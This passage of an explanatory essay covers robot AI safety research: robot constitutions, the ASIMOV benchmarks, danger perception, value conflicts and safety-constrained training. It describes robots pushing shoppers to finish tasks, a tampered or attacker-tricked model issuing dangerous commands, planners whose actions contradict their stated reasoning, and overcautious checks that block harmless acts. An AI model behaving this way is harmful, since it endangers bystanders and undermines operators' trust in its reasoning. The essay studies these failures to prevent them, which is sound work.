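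Even before a robot enters a store, its training can add pressure to complete tasks. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to copy recordings of robots doing tasks, often under human remote control. The network gets no reward for completing a task during this copying, but the choice of recordings can still add pressure. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, say that developers currently focus on collecting expert recordings of successful outcomes only.

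Suppose operators record 1,000 trips in the last-carton case, leaving politely on 950 and pushing the shopper on 50. A developer who keeps only the successful trips discards the 950 polite ones, because the robot came home without milk, and is left with the 50 that contain a push. An action model that copied those faithfully would push every time, even though nobody wrote a reward and 95% of the original recordings showed good behaviour.

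If the operators had recorded only empty aisles, the action model would have no example of how to reach for a carton when somebody is standing in front of it. Its behaviour would then depend on how it generalised from other recordings, which is hard to predict.

Some developers add a stage that trains the action model on people's preferences between outcomes, as chatbot developers do. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* points out that this is harder with robots because physical trials are expensive and a mistake during training can hurt somebody.

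### Written rules

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model reads before it judges an action. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write the rules themselves, starting from images of everyday tasks in homes and offices:

1. A vision-language model suggests a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change.
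2. The vision-language model invents good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.
3. A language model merges the rules into a constitution. In the most successful version, it adds a rule only if the list does not already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict.
4. The model imagines a case in which following a rule would go wrong, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats the process.

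The last step would soon change a rule such as "never push anyone". Given the case of the child and the falling shelf, the model might add "unless this prevents a serious injury". The ban would then become a ranking of duties stated in words, and the planner would have to decide what counts as serious. Sermanet and colleagues found that the rules tended to be general and wordy after ten rounds of amendment.

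Some of the generated rules fit the store well. One puts other people's safety and well-being above the robot's goals. Another requires the robot to obtain consent before performing any action, which protects the shopper but, read literally, would also make the robot ask permission to pick up a carton. The model would have to interpret such rules in the aisle.

To test constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark from altered images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro read a constitution, a situation and an instruction, and judged whether the instruction broke the rules. Its score was the share of judgements that matched people's. In a second, hostile mode, the researchers imitated a model that somebody has tampered with by prompting Gemini to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

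The table includes the three laws from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Hostile mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
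| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is due in large part to results in the hostile mode. In normal mode, the longest constitution scored only 4.1 points higher than no constitution, and even that comparison is uneven because, without rules to check, the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question. Amendment improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse.

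An agreement rate of 87.7% also means about one judgement in eight was wrong. Some errors block harmless acts. In a live demonstration, the model rejected cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Other errors let bad instructions through, and a planner that keeps trying will find those errors, much as a reward maximiser does. If each harmful plan has an independent one-in-eight chance of being wrongly cleared, the chance that at least one of five passes is about 49%.

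Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the check in a separate, protected module between the planner and the robot's body, where it would filter actions using written rules. They did not build the whole system, but they tested the check on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the main model into giving a dangerous command. With some constitutions, the check caught every dangerous command. It also caught them all without a constitution when the prompt told the checking model to reason first and to treat the scene as real.

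A companion paper, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), drew its rules from 824 works, mostly science fiction. The rules raised the model's agreement with people from 79.4% to 95.8% on 51 questions, such as whether a spaceship's computer should let a crew member back in. The higher score is hard to apply to a robot in a shop aisle, because the model answered in text and most people would find many of the choices obvious.

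### Recognising danger through a camera

A robot can apply a rule about people only if it recognises what is happening in front of it. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos, and 164 images paired with a physical limit, such as a robot's maximum load.

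The three leading models averaged 92.3% at naming the most likely injury in a written scenario. They did worse at judging the effects of an action, with top scores of 74% for whether it made an injury more or less likely and 66% for how severe the remaining danger was. When the models were shown video instead of text, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

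For the images, the researchers gave each model a limit in plain words and asked it to point to objects that fell within that limit. The models pointed to forbidden objects in 38.6% to 75% of cases because they failed to connect the stated rule with what the image showed. "Do not push people" is easier to apply than a rule about the shape of a gripper, but the robot still has to detect that its basket is about to hit somebody's legs.

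Timing is another difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury were off by an average of 0.75 seconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels about 38 centimetres in that time, which is a good reason to leave emergency braking to a faster system.

These models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. In the tests, smaller, faster models also generally did worse, which matters for any household robot that has to run its model on board. More time to reason helped the models, including the small ones, but a robot approaching a shopper may not have that time.

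Google DeepMind has since added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planner's control over the action model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planner should refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits, stop the robot when a person is too close, avoid giving the action model tasks it is unlikely to complete, and ask for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. In the store, ASIMOV-Agentic would test whether the planner withholds the instruction "pick up the milk" until the shopper has moved.

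Many older tests give the robot a dangerous instruction and check whether it refuses. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes one such test, SafeAgentBench, in which the most cautious of nine household agents refused only 10% of detailed hazardous tasks when running on the now-old GPT-4. But a robot that refused all of them could still push the shopper, because the instruction to buy milk is not hazardous. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) makes the same point about homes, where a harmless instruction can become risky as the scene changes. In such cases, the robot should finish the job safely rather than refuse it.

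### Choosing between values

Many household decisions are not about danger. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a robot that finds water spilled in a hallway and a woman crouching against the wall, crying. It could mop up the water or comfort her, and neither choice is simply correct.

Language models and an image generator produced 8,707 household scenes of this kind, with 59,612 possible actions. Profiles of survey respondents in 64 countries were used to vary the scenes. For each action, a language model wrote the reactions of the people affected and inferred from them which value the action prioritized.

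Han and colleagues then tested ten vision-language models used in robotics. When free to choose, the models tended to favour safety and accommodation (fitting in with people's routines) over privacy and the protection of sensitive information. A shopper may benefit from the preference for safety, but she might mind being filmed by a robot that gives her privacy little weight.

Next, the researchers told the models which value to put first. When that value matched the model's default choice, the models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When it conflicted with the default, they did so only 13% to 25% of the time, an average of about 20%, which is roughly what picking at random would achieve. Even when a model could correctly identify the value behind an action, its success rate in these conflicts stayed below 30%.

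A robot that keeps its default behavior despite instructions can protect people. If an owner told it to put speed above courtesy, the shopper would be better off if the instruction had no effect. But the robot would also ignore an owner who asked for more respect for privacy. Further training on the scenes raised one small model's success in conflicts from 18% to 78%, which would make it more responsive to both kinds of instruction. Most of the ten models have only 2 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so larger planners may behave differently.

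The results provide little evidence about whether any of these models would push the shopper. Every action on the list had to pass a check that it was feasible and did not overlook a major safety concern, so a shove was unlikely to appear. A planner that picks "ask her to move" from a list also might not generate that option without one. The choice does not specify how the robot moves, either. It might ask from two metres away and wait for an answer, or keep rolling forward as it spoke.

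### When reasoning and movement disagree

Sinha and colleagues distinguish reasoning errors, action errors, and mismatches between a robot's reasoning and its actions. In the store, the robot would make a reasoning error if it planned to shove the shopper because its errand was urgent. It would make an action error if it planned to reach past her without touching her but its arm hit her anyway. In their own example, a robot correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips but crushes it.

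A planner might write in its reasoning that the robot should wait for the shopper, then issue a command that sends the arm forward. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a similar case, in which an agent reasoned explicitly about obstacles and then produced plans that ignored them. In a separate evaluation, a general-purpose model steered the robot's gripper directly, and researchers stopped the physical tests after unsafe actions damaged hardware.

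A robot can also behave well for the wrong reason. It might wait behind the shopper because it has mistaken her for a pillar. A tester would see good behaviour, but a similar mistake could lead the robot to push someone, for example if it took them for a swinging door.

Each fault needs a different repair. A constitution can correct a plan that permits shoving, and better training can correct a clumsy arm, but neither repair fixes the other fault. An inspector can catch a mismatch between reasoning and action only by comparing the written reasoning with the commands and the resulting movement. An inspector who read only the reasoning would approve both the robot with the clumsy arm and the one whose commands contradicted its conclusion.

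Sinha and colleagues add that mismatched timing between layers can cause unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce alone. For example, the planner might detect a clear shelf and correctly command "pick up the milk", but a shopper steps in a second later. If the action model keeps following the command and the planner has not yet checked the scene again, the robot's arm will hit her.

### Training action models to avoid harm

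One response is to build the limit into the action model. SafeVLA, a 2025 method, does this with reinforcement learning under safety constraints, the same approach used for the push limits discussed earlier. Training therefore still involves a task reward and its value gap, even if the finished robot computes neither while it is in the aisle.

*VLSA* (2025) objects that such training usually treats safety as a soft objective, and that nothing enforces a boundary once the robot is at work. It argues for an extra layer that applies explicit constraints to the action model's output without retraining the model. This layer would suit a rule about minimum distance from the shopper's body, but a geometric constraint against standing in her way until she gives up would be harder to write.

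*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises the usual training with an adjustable penalty because it can leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its method learns from camera images to estimate which situations the robot can still keep safe, much as the backward search did for the robot that needed room to brake. Training improves the robot's task performance within that safe region and teaches it to move back inside when it nears the edge.

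Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports 57% less accumulated safety cost on average than SafeVLA and a task success rate 0.13 higher. Safety and success could also improve together in a store if the robot had been bumping into people without any benefit to its task. But a 57% cut is far from a ban, since a robot that pushed someone on one trip in 20 would still do so on about one trip in 47.

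The safety scores in this training come from a vision-language model that follows a written marking scheme, so people don't have to label every step. The robot also learns from these scores which actions are wrong, so if the marking scheme covers collisions but not intimidation, the training would not discourage the robot from crowding the shopper.

*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the practice into a learned video simulator, so nobody gets hurt while the robot learns. The simulator predicts what the camera would see after each action and estimates progress and the risk of collision. However, Sinha and colleagues warn that such simulators are often unreliable in situations missing from their training data. If the training videos never showed a person losing her balance, the simulated shopper might not stumble when shoved.

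### Robots now in use

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, report that 1X Technologies is already shipping NEO, a two-legged home robot, to customers. They also cite a claim by Diligent Robotics that its Moxi robots have made more than 1.25 million deliveries in hospitals. That count does not measure how often the robots blocked or bumped people on the way.

Eide and Holt complain that makers publish selected demonstrations and that hospitals cannot independently check the limits of what they buy. They say existing robot standards cover matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot recognises when it should decline to act. Their employer is promoting its own certification scheme, so they have an interest in finding this gap. The scheme, which is still a proposal, would not count a robot's record in an institution towards permission to work in a private home, and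 its three settings (industrial sites, certified institutions and households) do not obviously include a supermarket.

Google DeepMind is fairly open about the limits of its safeguards. Hansen and Xu say their planner halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research, not a guaranteed safety-rated system. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), users should not rely on the model for safety-critical work, including where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, as seems to be the case in a crowded shop.

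Even if the stop worked perfectly, it would suit a factory better than a store. In an ordinary aisle, the robot could halt at a distance and ask the shopper to move. But on a busy Saturday someone would always be nearby, so the robot would never reach the milk.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that build the models. *RobotValues* comes from a university, but it tests choices about images and involves no robot. Part of the difficulty, according to Sinha and colleagues, is that testing safety in the real world is itself unsafe, slow and costly, so developers have to combine simulations and question sets with a limited number of physical trials.

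An independent laboratory could test whether the robot pushes people without endangering anyone. It could stand a padded dummy in front of a shelf, send the robot for milk, and record the planner's reasoning, its commands and the force of any contact. If the robot completed 300 independent trials without a push, the laboratory could be 95% confident that it pushes on fewer than 1% of such trips. At a rate just below 1%, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each found one shopper in the way each day would still push almost ten people a day.
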